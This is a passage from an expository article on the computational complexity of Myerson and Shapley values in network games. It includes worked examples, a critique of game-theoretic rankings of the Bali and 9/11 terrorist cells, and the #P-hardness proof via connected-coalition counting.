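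Dividends also show more clearly how the rival rules from the previous section differ. On a tree, the position value and the average tree solution distribute the same dividends as the Myerson value, but in unequal shares. The position value divides a dividend in proportion to the number of links each member has inside the coalition. Baron and colleagues show that a member's share under the average tree solution is the fraction of roots from which that member is the highest-placed in the coalition. In the star, the hub is above a given leaf for three of the four possible roots, so it gets three quarters of that pair's dividend.

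| Rule | Hub's part of the 2 it shares with one leaf | Hub's part of the 2 from two leaves | Hub's total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Myerson value | 1 | 2/3 | 6 |
| Position value | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Average tree solution | 3/2 | 1 | 17/2 |

### What cycles do

On a network with cycles, a coalition T may have several smallest connected sets around it, so its dividend can no longer be assigned to a single set. Suppose four players form a ring in which players 1 and 4 are each linked to both 2 and 3, and the pair {1,4} has a dividend of 1 while every other coalition has a dividend of 0. Players 1 and 4 can reach each other through either player 2 or player 3.

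In the restricted game {1,2,4} is worth 1, and so is {1,3,4}. Both have dividend 1. The coalition of all four is also worth 1, but its subsets already account for 2, so its dividend is −1. Splitting the three dividends equally gives

$$\mu_1=\mu_4=\frac13+\frac13-\frac14=\frac{5}{12},\qquad \mu_2=\mu_3=\frac13-\frac14=\frac1{12}$$

If player 3 were the only go-between connecting players 1 and 4, each of the three would get 1/3. A second go-between would cut player 3's share to 1/12, and a third would cut it to 1/30. With m go-betweens, each receives 2/(m(m + 1)(m + 2)), because a go-between adds value only if it arrives after players 1 and 4 and before all the other go-betweens.

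The general method, inclusion and exclusion, adds the dividend for every route, subtracts it for every union of two routes, adds it back for every union of three, and so on. This is quick on one ring, but the work grows quickly when rings are connected. Ten rings of four players, joined end to end at opposite corners, have only 31 players but 1,024 routes from one end to the other. In each ring, a union of routes includes either or both of the two go-betweens, so a single dividend on the two end players spreads over 3^10 = 59,049 connected coalitions. With 20 rings and 61 players, it spreads over about 3.5 billion.

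Owen's argument also works for networks with cycles if the players on each cycle are all linked to one another, because two players then still have only one route without a detour. Such networks are called cycle-complete. The example network is cycle-complete because its only cycle is a triangle, which is why the dividend of {1,4} could go to only one coalition.

### Sums of link weights and majority votes

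Whether a value is easy to compute also depends on the game. In *On the Complexity of Cooperative Solution Concepts*, Deng and Papadimitriou (1994) proposed judging rules of division partly by computing time, arguing that a notion of fairness is itself unfair if people need a supercomputer to apply it. They pointed out that this criterion makes sense only for games with a short description. If the input is a list of all 2^n worths, an algorithm that takes 2^n steps counts as fast because its running time is proportional to the length of its input.

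Their main example was a network with a weight on each link, where a coalition is worth the total weight of the links between its members. They suggested thinking of cities that divide the income from the highways connecting them. The Shapley value gives each city half the income of every highway that ends there. Each link's weight is the dividend of the pair it joins, and all other dividends are 0. The Myerson value equals the Shapley value here, because every link inside a coalition lies within one of its connected parts. The Shapley calculation extends to games that assign a weight to each of a list of larger groups. The members of each group split its weight equally, and the calculation is quick if the list is not too long.

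Even when the Shapley value is easy to compute, other questions about the game can be hard. If some links have negative weights, deciding whether any coalition would earn more alone than the Shapley value gives it is NP-complete, meaning it is as hard as any yes-or-no problem whose solutions can be checked quickly.

Weighted majority games have an equally short description, but their Shapley value is hard to compute. Each player has a number of votes, and a coalition is worth 1 if it has more than half of all votes and 0 otherwise. These games can have very many dividends. With 21 players who have one vote each, every coalition of 11 or more players has a nonzero dividend, which makes 1,048,576 coalitions, half of the total. Deng and Papadimitriou proved that computing the Shapley value in weighted majority games is #P-complete, meaning that it is #P-hard and that the value multiplied by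 n! is in #P.

The proof starts from the hard problem of counting how many selections from a list of whole numbers add up to exactly half the total. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 8 add up to 22, and two selections reach 11: {3,8} and {5,6}. Suppose the numbers are players' votes and one more player has a single vote. The total is then 23, so 12 votes win. The new player turns a losing coalition into a winning one only if the coalition has exactly 11 votes, which makes it a solution to the counting problem. Each solution has two members, so each adds 2! × 2!/5! = 1/30 to the new player's Shapley value, which is therefore 1/15. Dividing this value by 1/30 gives the number of solutions, so a fast way to compute Shapley values would also count solutions quickly. The counting problem stays hard even for lists whose solutions all have the same number of members, and for those lists this division always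 works.

The problem remains hard when the network is a tree. For example, we can double the four numbers, place these voters and the single-vote player at the leaves of a star, and give the hub one vote. A coalition then needs 24 of the 46 votes to win. The single-vote leaf is decisive only if the hub is present and the other leaves in the coalition have exactly 22 votes, so the number of solutions can also be found from this leaf's Myerson value.

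### Generating functions

Hard cases arise only when votes have many digits. In real assemblies the numbers are small, and many coalitions have the same number of votes. A generating function stores the number of coalitions with each vote total as a coefficient of a polynomial. For the votes 3, 5, 6 and 8, the product (1 + x³)(1 + x⁵)(1 + x⁶)(1 + x⁸) has one factor per player. Choosing 1 from a factor leaves the player out, and choosing the power of x puts the player in. The coefficient of x¹¹ is 2 because two coalitions have 11 votes.

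*Generating functions for computing power indices efficiently* (2000) applied this method to voting games without a network and analysed how long the computation takes. Fernández, Algaba and colleagues extended it to voters on a tree in *Generating functions for computing the Myerson value* (2002).

A star shows how the two fit together. Let players 1, 2 and 4 be leaves with 1, 2 and 3 votes, and let player 3 be the hub with 1 vote. Four of the seven votes win. No leaf can win alone, and leaves cannot cooperate without the hub, so every winning coalition contains player 3. A second variable, y, records how many leaves are in a coalition, because Shapley's weights depend on size:

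$$(1+xy)(1+x^2y)(1+x^3y)=1+xy+x^2y+x^3y+x^3y^2+x^4y^2+x^5y^2+x^6y^3$$

The hub is decisive when the leaves that came before it have at least 3 votes in total. The terms with x³ or a higher power represent one coalition of one leaf, three of two leaves and one of three leaves. With four players, Shapley's weights for coalitions of these sizes are 1/12, 1/12 and 1/4, so the hub's value is 1/12 + 3/12 + 1/4 = 7/12.

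The calculation for a leaf omits that leaf's factor, so for player 4 the product is 1 + xy + x²y + x³y². Player 4 is decisive if the hub has already arrived and the other leaves already present have at most 2 votes in total, which covers the first three terms. These terms correspond to one, two and two earlier arrivals, counting the hub. Each has weight 1/12, so player 4's value is 1/4.

| Player | Votes | Value without a network | Value on the star |
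| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 2 | 2 | 1/6 | 1/12 |
| 3 (hub) | 1 | 1/6 | 7/12 |
| 4 | 3 | 1/2 | 1/4 |

The polynomial saves little computation with three leaves but much more with thirty. Thirty leaves form more than a billion coalitions, but if each leaf has at most 10 votes, there are at most 301 vote totals and 31 coalition sizes, so the computer stores at most 9,331 coefficients. Adding a player multiplies the polynomial by one more factor, which updates each coefficient once.

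On deeper trees, players in a branch can join a coalition only if the player at the top of the branch does. If a player with one vote is attached to player 4, the factor 1 + x³y becomes 1 + x³y(1 + xy), and the same nesting works for branches of any depth. The Myerson value also depends on how many neighbours a connected coalition has, and a third variable can count them.

Fernández and colleagues say their algorithms run in polynomial time. Since the problem is #P-hard even on a star, the bound must depend on the number of votes, not just on the number of digits needed to write them. If the votes had 30 digits, the polynomial would have far too many terms to store.

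They applied their method to the Council of Ministers of the European Union, which then had 15 members with 87 votes in total. The polynomial therefore has at most 1,408 coefficients, while there are 32,768 coalitions. A computer could easily have gone through all the coalitions, so the application illustrates the method but did not need it. The assumption of a tree is also hard to defend for governments that can all talk to each other. *Voting power on a graph connected political space* (Benati and Vittucci Marzetti, 2021) uses a different kind of network for the Council. It places voters along a political line, links everyone who has the same preferred position, and adds links between neighbouring positions.

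Polynomials can also count paths instead of votes. Trukhina and Mazalov (2014) used them for the Myerson value in *Generating functions and the Myerson vector in communication networks*. When worth depends on distance, as in the path-sharing rule, a player's value on a tree depends only on how many paths of each length include the player. Each branch leaving the player has a polynomial in which the coefficient of x^t is the number of people in that branch who are t links away from the player. The sum of these polynomials counts the paths that end at the player, and the products of each pair count the paths that pass through the player. At the hub of a star with three leaves, each branch has the polynomial x, so the count is 3x + 3x². Replacing x^t by 2δ^t/(t + 1) gives the hub a value of 3δ + 2δ², without any sum over coalitions.

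### Splitting the network

In *Splitting graphs when calculating Myerson value for pure overhead games*, Gómez, González-Arangüena and colleagues (2004) extended known results for trees and cycle-complete networks, and studied when a network can be split into smaller ones and the values computed there. They concentrated on pure overhead games, in which every group that operates has the same fixed cost, whatever its size.

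The example network shows why overheads suit this approach. If the overhead cost is 1, the restricted worth of a coalition is minus the number of its connected parts. The network consists of the triangle {1,2,3} and the link {3,4}, which share only player 3. The number of connected parts in a coalition is the number in the triangle plus the number in the link, minus 1 if player 3 is a member, because both counts then include player 3's part. By additivity, the values can be computed separately for each of these terms and then added. Each player in the triangle pays 1/3, and each player on the link pays 1/2. Player 3 pays both shares but gets 1 back, and so receives 1/6. Together the four players pay 1.

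Two 15-player networks that share one player have 29 players in total. Handling the pieces separately means evaluating 2 × 2^15 = 65,536 coalitions instead of about 537 million. This split would not work if a coalition's worth were its size squared, because players 1 and 4 are in different pieces but also produce something together. Gómez and colleagues therefore identified a family of compatible games for each way of dividing a network.

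### Beyond trees

In 2007 Algaba and colleagues published algorithms that compute the Myerson value through dividends. Dividends can be computed recursively on any network, from the smallest connected coalitions to the largest, but finding each coalition's dividend requires subtracting the dividends of all the connected coalitions inside it. With 20 players all linked to each other, there are about a million coalitions and about 3.5 billion pairs in which one contains the other. Doing the subtractions one player at a time avoids most of that work, but still requires processing every connected coalition.

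Skibski and colleagues surveyed the field in 2014, found no dedicated algorithm for the Myerson value on arbitrary networks, and supplied one. Earlier methods covered trees and cycle-complete networks on which the game has few dividends or the voting weights are small, as well as overhead games on networks that can be split into pieces. Most real contact networks are neither trees nor cycle-complete, because they have cycles among people who are not all linked to each other.

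Games that assign 0 to disconnected coalitions could not be handled for another reason. The proof that disconnected coalitions have no dividend uses Myerson's convention that a disconnected coalition is worth the sum of its connected parts. In the simplest connectivity game, with single players worth 1, the disconnected pair {1,4} in the example network is worth 0, so its dividend is 0 − 1 − 1 = −2.

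## Connectivity games and the ranking of covert networks, 2004 to 2013

In *A connectivity game for graphs*, Amer and Giménez (2004) measured how much each node matters for holding a network together. They used the simplest connectivity game, in which connected coalitions are worth 1 and disconnected ones 0, and scored the nodes by the Shapley value and related averages.

### Gains and losses from joining

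A newcomer raises a coalition's worth from 0 to 1 by connecting its separate parts, and lowers it from 1 to 0 by arriving with no link to any member. Amer and Giménez call the first effect active connectivity and the second reactive connectivity. Otherwise the worth stays the same, except that the first player to arrive adds 1 if a lone player counts as connected. The table shows how often each event happens on the example network when players arrive in random order.

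| Player | Arrives first (+1) | Connects the others (+1) | Disconnects the others (−1) | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1/4 | never | 1/12, joining {4} | 1/6 |
| 2 | 1/4 | never | 1/12, joining {4} | 1/6 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 5/12, joining {1,4}, {2,4} or {1,2,4} | never | 2/3 |
| 4 | 1/4 | never | 1/4, joining {1}, {2} or {1,2} | 0 |

Player 3 has the highest value because players 1 and 2 can reach player 4 only through player 3. If player 4 and at least one of players 1 and 2 arrive before player 3, their coalition is worth 0. Player 3 then joins as a cut vertex and raises the worth to 1. Player 4 has a value of 0 but is not a null player. It changes the coalition's worth in half of all orders, and the gains and losses cancel.

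In a larger group the losses win. Suppose k players are all linked to each other, and an outsider is linked to only one of them, the hub. The outsider arrives first with probability 1/(k + 1) and adds 1. The outsider also arrives before the hub with probability 1/2, and in every such order, except those in which the outsider is first, the arrival disconnects the coalition. The outsider's value is therefore

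$$\frac{1}{k+1}-\left(\frac12-\frac{1}{k+1}\right)=\frac{2}{k+1}-\frac12$$

With k = 3, this is the example network and the outsider's value is 0. With k = 4, the outsider gets −1/10, the hub gets 13/20 and the other three get 3/20 each. As the group grows, the outsider's value approaches −1/2.

Amer and Giménez also analysed the effect of adding a link. If players 1 and 4 of the example network link up, the four values become 1/3, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/6. Player 3's value falls from 2/3 to 1/3, because player 1 can now also connect player 4 to the rest. Players 1 and 4 gain 1/6 each. These gains must be equal because a new link affects only coalitions that contain both of its ends, which is enough for Myerson's fairness argument to apply. The values do not satisfy component efficiency, however. If a network splits into two parts, the coalition of all players is worth 0, so the players' values add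 up to 0, whatever each part is worth on its own.

The table counts a lone player as worth 1. If a lone player is worth 0, player 4 neither gains by arriving first nor loses by joining {1} or {2}. Player 4 now adds 1 to the worth of {3} and still reduces the worth of {1,2} by 1, so the value is still 1/12 − 1/12 = 0. The reasoning in the first section applies to any worth that all lone players share, so the other three values do not change either.

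### Weights for contacts and people

An intelligence service usually knows more about a group than who is in touch with whom. In *Key player identification*, Lindelauf and Blankers (2010) let the worth of a connected coalition depend on outside information as well as on the network. In *Cooperative game theoretic centrality analysis of terrorist networks*, Lindelauf, Hamers and Husslage (2013) developed this into a method for ranking terrorists by their Shapley values, to take account of personal attributes such as money or bomb-building skills.

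They used two formulas for the worth of a connected coalition, and gave disconnected coalitions 0 in both cases. The first uses link weights ω, which measure the amount of contact between two people, with E(S) standing for the links inside the coalition:

$$f(S)=\frac{|E(S)|}{\sum_{ij\in E(S)}\omega_{ij}}$$

This is 1 divided by the average weight of the links, so a coalition whose members communicate often is worth less than one whose members rarely do. That makes some sense for a covert group, where every contact risks discovery. It also means that the formula favours people with weak ties. A lone player has no links, so the fraction is 0/0 and the player's worth needs a separate rule, but any number gives the same Shapley values if it is the same for every lone player.

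The second formula gives each person i a weight w_i and adds up the weights in the coalition:

$$f(S)=\sum_{i\in S}w_i$$

On the example network, let players 1, 2 and 3 have weight 1 and vary the weight of player 4.

| Weight of player 4 | Players 1 and 2, each | Player 3 | Player 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3/4 | 25/12 | 5/12 |
| 4 | 1/2 | 10/3 | 8/3 |
| 7 | 1/4 | 55/12 | 59/12 |

Each extra unit of weight on player 4 raises player 4's value by 3/4 and player 3's by 5/12, since the others can reach player 4 only through player 3. It lowers the values of players 1 and 2 by 1/12 each, because the coalition now loses more worth when either of them joins player 4 without player 3.

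With this formula, the worth of a lone player affects the ranking. The table follows van der Zanden and colleagues, who let a lone player keep their own weight. If lone players are worth 0 instead, the bottom row becomes 3/4, 61/12 and 41/12, and player 3 moves ahead of player 4. In general, letting lone players keep their weights increases the lead of player i over player j by (w_i − w_j)/(n − 1). This effect is small in a network of 19 people with weights from 1 to 4, but it can change the order of players whose values are close.

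### The Bali bombing network

Lindelauf and colleagues' first case study was the cell that bombed two nightspots in Bali on 12 October 2002, killing 202 people. Their data come from Koschade's *A Social Network Analysis of Jemaah Islamiyah* (2006), a study of the militant group behind the attack. Koschade recorded contacts among 17 people between 6 and 11 October and scored each pair's contact from 1 (something like a single text message) to 5 (living together or having many weaker contacts).

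Koschade then calculated the three standard measures of centrality. Degree is the number of people someone has direct contact with. Closeness is high if someone can reach everyone else in few steps. Betweenness measures how often someone lies on the shortest paths between other people. The table gives closeness and betweenness as percentages of the largest possible score. The final column gives the Shapley value of the simple connectivity game on the same 63 links, ignoring the contact scores.

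| Person | Degree | Betweenness | Closeness | Shapley value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Samudra, field commander | 15 | 51.0 | 94.1 | 0.871 |
| Idris, logistics commander | 10 | 5.1 | 72.7 | 0.049 |
| Muklas, visiting senior leader | 9 | 1.9 | 69.6 | 0.036 |
| Azahari and five others in the bomb-making house, each | 9 | 1.4 | 69.6 | 0.034 |
| Feri, suicide bomber | 6 | 0.0 | 48.5 | −0.001 |
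| Amrozi, driver and standby | 4 | 0.3 | 55.2 | −0.004 |
| Mubarok, standby | 3 | 0.0 | 53.3 | −0.017 |
| Arnasan, suicide bomber, and four standby members, each | 5 | 0.0 | 57.1 | −0.028 |

Samudra ranks first in every column because Arnasan and the standby team were connected to the rest of the cell only through him. The standby team's members have negative values because any of them who joins a coalition before Samudra and the rest of the team is cut off from those already in it.

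Michalak and colleagues report that Lindelauf and colleagues judged their own ranking better than the standard ones at exposing the key players. For example, it placed Azahari, the bomb expert whom many considered the brain behind the operation, in the top five. It also placed Feri third, although the standard measures rank him low.

Both results depend on the contact scores, not just the shape of the network. Azahari had the same contacts as the five others in the house, so any measure that ignores the scores must give all six the same value. Without the scores, Feri is tenth. The link-weight formula explains both results if the weights are Koschade's scores. Azahari's contacts with two housemates, Patek and Sarijo, score 2, while most contacts within the house score 5. Koschade mentions that these two did not know exactly who Azahari was and called him "Alan". Lower scores make a coalition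 worth more, so those two scores are enough to put Azahari above Imron, Dulmatin, Ghoni and Patek, whose other scores are all at least as high as his.

Feri arrived on 10 October, and his six contacts each score 1. The contact between Imron and Ghoni scores 5, so the pair is worth 1/5. If Feri joins them, the three links have a total weight of 7, so the coalition is worth 3/7. If Sarijo joins instead, the total is 15 and the worth stays at 1/5. Feri's high rank therefore reflects how briefly he was there, and anyone who arrived late and met the same six people would have ranked the same.

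Arnasan, the other suicide bomber, detonated the van, which held about a tonne of explosives, outside the Sari Club. He has the same contacts and scores as the four standby members, whom Samudra sent home to Java two days earlier, so any ranking calculated only from these contacts and scores must place all five equal. This is a problem for the argument that a covert group should keep its most valuable members away from everyone until the last moment.

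### The hijackers of 11 September

The second case study used a network of the 19 hijackers of 11 September 2001, with 32 links between them, that Valdis Krebs had compiled from public sources. Lindelauf and colleagues included information about individuals in this analysis. *Math helps to find terrorists*, an article in Tilburg University's newspaper Univers, mentions attendance at meetings and training camps, and signs of radicalisation such as suicide testaments.

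Their top five were Abdul Aziz al-Omari, Hamza Alghamdi, Waleed Alshehri, Hani Hanjour and Marwan al-Shehhi. Mohamed Atta, widely believed to have been a ringleader, came sixth. A later analysis of a larger network of 36 people ranked him higher.

Three of the same researchers and two others soon changed the game in *Ranking Terrorists in Networks* (Husslage, Borm and colleagues, 2014) so that a disconnected coalition is worth as much as its best connected part. They reasoned that a group that has lost touch with some of its members can still be dangerous. Under this rule, adding a player never lowers a coalition's worth. In the earlier example of four linked players and an outsider, the rule raises the outsider's value in the simple game, with lone players worth 0, from −1/10 to 1/20.

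The worth of a connected coalition of two or more players is now the sum of its members' weights multiplied by its largest link weight, and a lone player is worth 0. Using the 9/11 Commission's report, Husslage and colleagues gave Atta and Ziad Jarrah a weight of 4, al-Shehhi and Khalid al-Mihdhar 3, Nawaf al-Hazmi 2 and everyone else 1. All the links had the same weight. The new top five were Atta, Jarrah, al-Shehhi, al-Hazmi and Hanjour.

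Husslage and colleagues tested how much this ranking depends on details of the data. They randomly added or removed up to four links in 1,000 simulations, gave four random people new weights in another 1,000, and raised the weight of each link in turn. To compare rankings, they added up penalties for everyone who entered or left the top five, with larger penalties when a high-ranked person left or a low-ranked person entered. A random ranking scores about 4.18 on average, and replacing one person in the top five adds at least 0.27 to the score. Nearly all the simulations scored well below the random average, and the researchers concluded that the ranking is robust to small changes.

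The ranking is much less robust to the choice of game. On the same scale, the 2013 top five is 2.84 away from the 2014 top five, because Atta, Jarrah and al-Hazmi replaced al-Omari, Alghamdi and Alshehri. Different personal weights may account for part of this difference. Either way, the researchers' modelling decisions mattered far more than losing a few links would.

### Judging a ranking

These comparisons show that the Shapley value can rank people differently from degree, closeness and betweenness, and the Bali data make it possible to trace the difference to particular contact scores. They do not show whether the new ranking is more accurate, because nobody had an independent measure of each person's importance. The researchers already knew who had built the bombs and who had flown the planes, and could judge a ranking by whether familiar names came out on top. With personal weights,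 the reasoning is partly circular. Atta's weight of 4 already reflects a judgement that he was important, so his first place in 2014 is weak evidence for the method.

In practice, the people who use the ranking would set the weights. Hamers, Husslage and Lindelauf (2019), in *Coöperatieve speltheorie en terroristische netwerken*, an article on cooperative game theory and terrorist networks, say that this is a job for the security services' analysts and that reliable data on covert networks are scarce. The method then combines an analyst's judgements with a contact map in a consistent way, which may be useful, but the result can be no better than those judgements.

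A fairer test would use importance ratings from experts who had not seen the ranking, or an estimate of how much each person's arrest would have damaged the plot. Koschade attempted the second kind of assessment for Bali and concluded that Samudra was the cell's weakest point, since his capture could have isolated the standby team and Arnasan. But Koschade also thought that Idris could probably have taken over. The connectivity game does not account for such a replacement, because its links are fixed and a cell that loses its connecting member stays disconnected.

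*Leaderless Covert Networks* (Husslage, Lindelauf and Hamers, 2012) uses the spread of the values to test whether a covert network has clear leaders, and concludes that the Bali network had none. That is hard to reconcile with the group's own result for the simple game, in which Samudra receives 0.871 of a total of 1. Weighting the links may make the values more equal, but if they are nearly equal, small differences between third and sixth place do not mean much.

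### Why brute force stopped at about 25

Both case studies were small enough for the researchers to examine every coalition. The Bali network has 131,072 coalitions and the hijackers' network has 524,288. A network of 25 players has about 33.5 million coalitions and 419 million marginal contributions, which an ordinary computer can still handle.

Memory soon becomes a problem too. The fastest simple program stores the worth of every coalition so that it tests each one for connectivity only once. At eight bytes per coalition, this takes 268 megabytes for 25 players, 8.6 gigabytes for 30 and 550 gigabytes for 36. A program that recalculates the worths saves this memory but repeats the connectivity tests.

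Running time is the other limit. Exact calculation becomes a problem at 25 players, according to both Michalak and colleagues and *A New Approximation Method for the Shapley Value* (2016). Krebs's full network, including accomplices, had 69 people, so Lindelauf and colleagues analyzed only the 19 hijackers.

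## The proof that exact values are intractable, 2013

The 2013 hardness proof by Michalak and colleagues makes it very unlikely that any algorithm can compute exact Shapley values quickly on every network, even for the simplest connectivity game. A better algorithm than brute force might still have handled Krebs's network of 69 people. The proof relates Shapley values to the number of connected coalitions, which researchers on network reliability had already studied.

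### From counts to values

Since every worth in the simplest game is 0 or 1, Shapley's formula for player i splits into a sum over the connected coalitions that contain i, minus a sum over those that do not. Within each sum, coalitions of the same size have the same weight. Let a_k be the number of connected coalitions of size k that contain player i, and b_k the number that do not. Then

$$\phi_i=\sum_{k=1}^{n}\frac{(k-1)!\,(n-k)!}{n!}\,a_k-\sum_{k=1}^{n-1}\frac{k!\,(n-k-1)!}{n!}\,b_k$$

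For player 3 of the example network, the counts and weights are:

| Size k | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Connected coalitions with player 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Weight of each | 1/4 | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 |
| Connected coalitions without player 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Weight of each | 1/12 | 1/12 | 1/4 | – |

The first sum is 1 and the second is 1/3, so player 3's value is 2/3, as before. The first sum is the probability that player 3 and everyone who arrived earlier form a connected coalition, which is certain here because player 3 is linked to everyone. The second is the probability that the earlier arrivals are connected without player 3.

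With 69 players, a player's Shapley value depends on at most 137 counts. The connected coalitions without player i are those of the network with i removed, and subtracting their counts from the totals gives the counts for coalitions that include i. A fast way to count connected coalitions by size would therefore give all the Shapley values quickly, by counting once on the whole network and once with each player removed. The 2013 proof shows the converse, that a fast way to compute Shapley values would also give a fast way to count connected coalitions.

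### Turning links into players

The proof starts from counting connected spanning subgraphs, a problem already known to be #P-complete. A spanning subgraph keeps all the nodes of a network and any selection of its links. A triangle has 8 of them, and 4 are connected: the three with two links and the triangle itself. Michalak and colleagues cite Welsh for the result that the problem is #P-complete even on planar networks, which can be drawn without crossing links, and on bipartite networks, whose nodes form two groups with links only between the groups. They credit Colin McQuillan of the University of Liverpool with the sketch of the argument that follows.

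A spanning subgraph selects links, whereas a coalition selects players. Placing a new node in the middle of each link removes this difference, because including the new node amounts to keeping the link. But a coalition can also leave out some of the original nodes, which a spanning subgraph cannot. The construction therefore attaches A extra nodes to each original node, all linked to that node and to each other. A connected coalition that includes an original node stays connected whichever of that node's extra nodes join, so each original node included multiplies the number of coalitions by 2^A, and the coalitions with all the original nodes vastly outnumber the others.

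For the triangle, the connected coalitions of the enlarged network are:

| Corners in the coalition | Choices of corners and link nodes | Choices of extra nodes | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 4 | 2^(3A) | 4 × 2^(3A) |
| 2 | 12 | 2^(2A) | 12 × 2^(2A) |
| 1 | 12 | 2^A | 12 × 2^A |
| 0 | – | – | 3 × 2^A |

The 4 in the first row is the number of connected spanning subgraphs. Dividing the total by 2^(3A) gives 4 plus a remainder that shrinks as A grows. For a network with |V| nodes and |E| links, Michalak and colleagues keep the remainder below 1 by choosing A larger than the base-2 logarithm of |V| + 2^(|V|+|E|). For the triangle this means A = 7. The enlarged network then has 27 nodes and 8,587,136 connected coalitions. Dividing by 2^21 gives 4.09, which rounds down to 4. The paper's instruction to round up, which would give 5, is only a slip. The paper also overlooks the three coalitions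 made up of a single link node, but they are too few to affect the result.

Since A is about |V| + |E|, the enlarged network has polynomial size, so any fast way to count connected coalitions would also be a fast way to count connected spanning subgraphs. The same division works if each extra node is linked only to its original node, and the enlarged network is then bipartite, and planar if the original is.

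*The Exponential Time Complexity of Computing the Probability That a Graph Is Connected* (2010) gives a sharper bound for the starting problem, counting the connected spanning subgraphs of a network. If counting the solutions of logical formulas takes exponential time, as most researchers assume, then this problem takes time exponential in m/log² m for a network with m links. The bound for computing the values is weaker, because the construction turns m links into as many as about 2m² nodes. For a network of N players, it is exponential in roughly the square root of N. Under the same assumption, this rules out polynomial algorithms but still allows exact algorithms far faster than brute force.

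### Recovering the counts from Shapley values

The other half of the proof uses Shapley values to calculate the number of connected coalitions of each size. It adds an outsider with no links to a network of n players. Whenever the outsider joins a connected coalition, the coalition's worth falls from 1 to 0, so the outsider's Shapley value depends on how many connected coalitions there are. One value is not enough to determine the count for each size, but adding more isolated players changes the weight given to each size, which gives new equations.

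Write c_k for the number of connected coalitions of size k in the original network. If lone players are worth 0, which does not affect the Shapley values, the outsider's value when there are i other isolated players is

$$\phi=-\sum_{k=2}^{n}\frac{k!\,(n+i-k)!}{(n+i+1)!}\,c_k$$

On the example network, the outsider's value is −29/60 alone, −3/20 with one other isolated player and −29/420 with two. After clearing fractions, the three equations are

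$$2c_2+3c_3+12c_4=29,\qquad c_2+c_3+2c_4=9,\qquad 4c_2+3c_3+4c_4=29$$

Their only solution is c_2 = 4, c_3 = 3 and c_4 = 1. Adding the four single players gives the 12 connected coalitions listed in the first section.

Such a system always has exactly one solution. Dividing out factors common to a row or column leaves a table with entries (i + j)!, whose determinant is a product of squared factorials and so is never zero. Michalak and colleagues cite a published theorem for this step. They also check that the numbers in the calculation do not grow too long, since n! has many digits.

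The paper lets a lone player be worth 1 but omits two small terms. The first is the outsider's gain of 1 when it arrives first, since the paper's formula counts only losses. The second is the outsider's loss when it joins a coalition made up of just one of the other added players, which is connected until the outsider joins. Both terms are known in advance, so correcting for them is easy. Together with the terms for the original single players, they sum to zero, so the formula above starts at size 2.

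The hardness proof also works without isolated players, in a connected network. The construction adds a hub linked to everyone, and links the outsider and the other added players only to that hub. Any coalition that includes the hub is connected, so the outsider can disconnect only coalitions without the hub, and the values again give a system of equations that can be solved for the counts.

The hardness result also covers the formulas that Lindelauf and colleagues used for terrorist networks. If every link weight is 1, their link-weight formula reduces to the simplest game. If every person's weight is 1, their other formula makes a connected coalition worth its size. The outsider then lowers the value by k when joining a connected coalition of size k, and solving the system gives k × c_k.

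### Node reliability, 1991

Engineers had reached the same counting problem by another route. Node reliability is the probability that the working nodes of a network can all communicate when each node works independently with probability p and links never fail. Brown and Mol (2017), in *The Shape of Node Reliability*, give the example of missile sites that must coordinate after an attack has destroyed some of them. At least one node must work, so the reliability is

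$$R(p)=\sum_{k=1}^{n}c_k\,p^k(1-p)^{n-k}$$

For the example network at p = 1/2, all 16 sets of working nodes are equally likely and 12 are connected, so the reliability is 3/4.

Averaging the reliability over p from 0 to 1 gives the second sum in the Shapley formula for an outsider. On the example network this average is 41/60. If a lone player is worth 1, the outsider contributes 1 when it arrives first, which happens with probability 1/5. Its value is therefore 1/5 − 41/60 = −29/60, as in the calculation above.

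Reliability can also fall when the nodes become more likely to work, just as a new member can disconnect a coalition. On a chain of six nodes, Brown and Mol found that it falls as p rises from about 0.21 to 0.59. When few nodes work, there is a good chance that only one does, and a single node counts as connected. When a few more work, they are likely to be scattered along the chain. Such a fall occurs on 37 of the 112 connected networks with six nodes and on 383 of the 853 with seven.

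Sutner, Satyanarayana and Suffel (1991), in *The Complexity of the Residual Node Connectedness Reliability Problem*, established how hard it is to compute these counts 22 years before the work on terrorist networks. Brown and Mol (2016), in *On the roots of the node reliability polynomial*, describe the result as showing that computing the counts by size is #P-complete even on planar bipartite networks. Tittmann, Averbouch and Makowsky (2008), in *The Enumeration of Vertex Induced Subgraphs*, credit the hardness on such networks to another 1991 paper, by Boesch, Satyanarayana and Suffel.

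The 1991 result had already established the first half of the 2013 proof, and for a narrower class of networks, those that are planar and bipartite. The 2013 paper added the connection to Shapley values. Together, the two results show that computing the Shapley values of the simplest connectivity game is #P-hard even on planar, bipartite networks, since adding isolated players to such a network keeps it planar and bipartite. This is a stronger theorem than the 2013 paper states.

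Counting all connected coalitions together is no easier than counting them by size. Replace every node with m copies, linked to each other and to all copies of the node's neighbours. A formula by Brown and Mol implies that the new network has

$$\sum_{k=1}^{n}c_k\,(2^m-1)^k$$

connected coalitions, because each member of an original coalition can be represented by any non-empty set of its copies. For the example network, this total is 12 with one copy and 210 with two. Totals for n different values of m are enough to solve for every c_k.

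### Coalitions of a fixed size

Some of the counts are easy to compute. There are n connected coalitions of size 1, and as many of size 2 as there are links. The number of connected coalitions of size 3 is the number of pairs of links that share a node, minus 2 for every triangle, since a triangle contains three such pairs but is only one coalition. The example network has five such pairs and one triangle, so c_3 = 3. The count for size n − 1 is n minus the number of cut vertices in the network.

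Checking every set of k nodes in a network of n nodes takes about n^k steps, so for a size such as k = 10 it soon becomes impractical as the network grows. A better algorithm might take f(k) × n³ steps, where f may grow quickly but the power of n does not depend on k. Jerrum and Meeks (2013) proved in *The Parameterised Complexity of Counting Connected Subgraphs and Graph Motifs* that counting connected sets of k nodes is #W[1]-hard, which makes an algorithm of this form very unlikely for any fixed power of n.

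Jerrum and Meeks start their proof from counting cliques, which are sets of nodes that are all linked to each other. Removing every existing link and adding every missing one turns each clique into an independent set, which has no links between its members. They then give the nodes k colours and look at sets with one node of each colour. They add helper nodes, each linked to all nodes of certain colours, so that they can work out how many of these sets are independent using only counts of connected sets.

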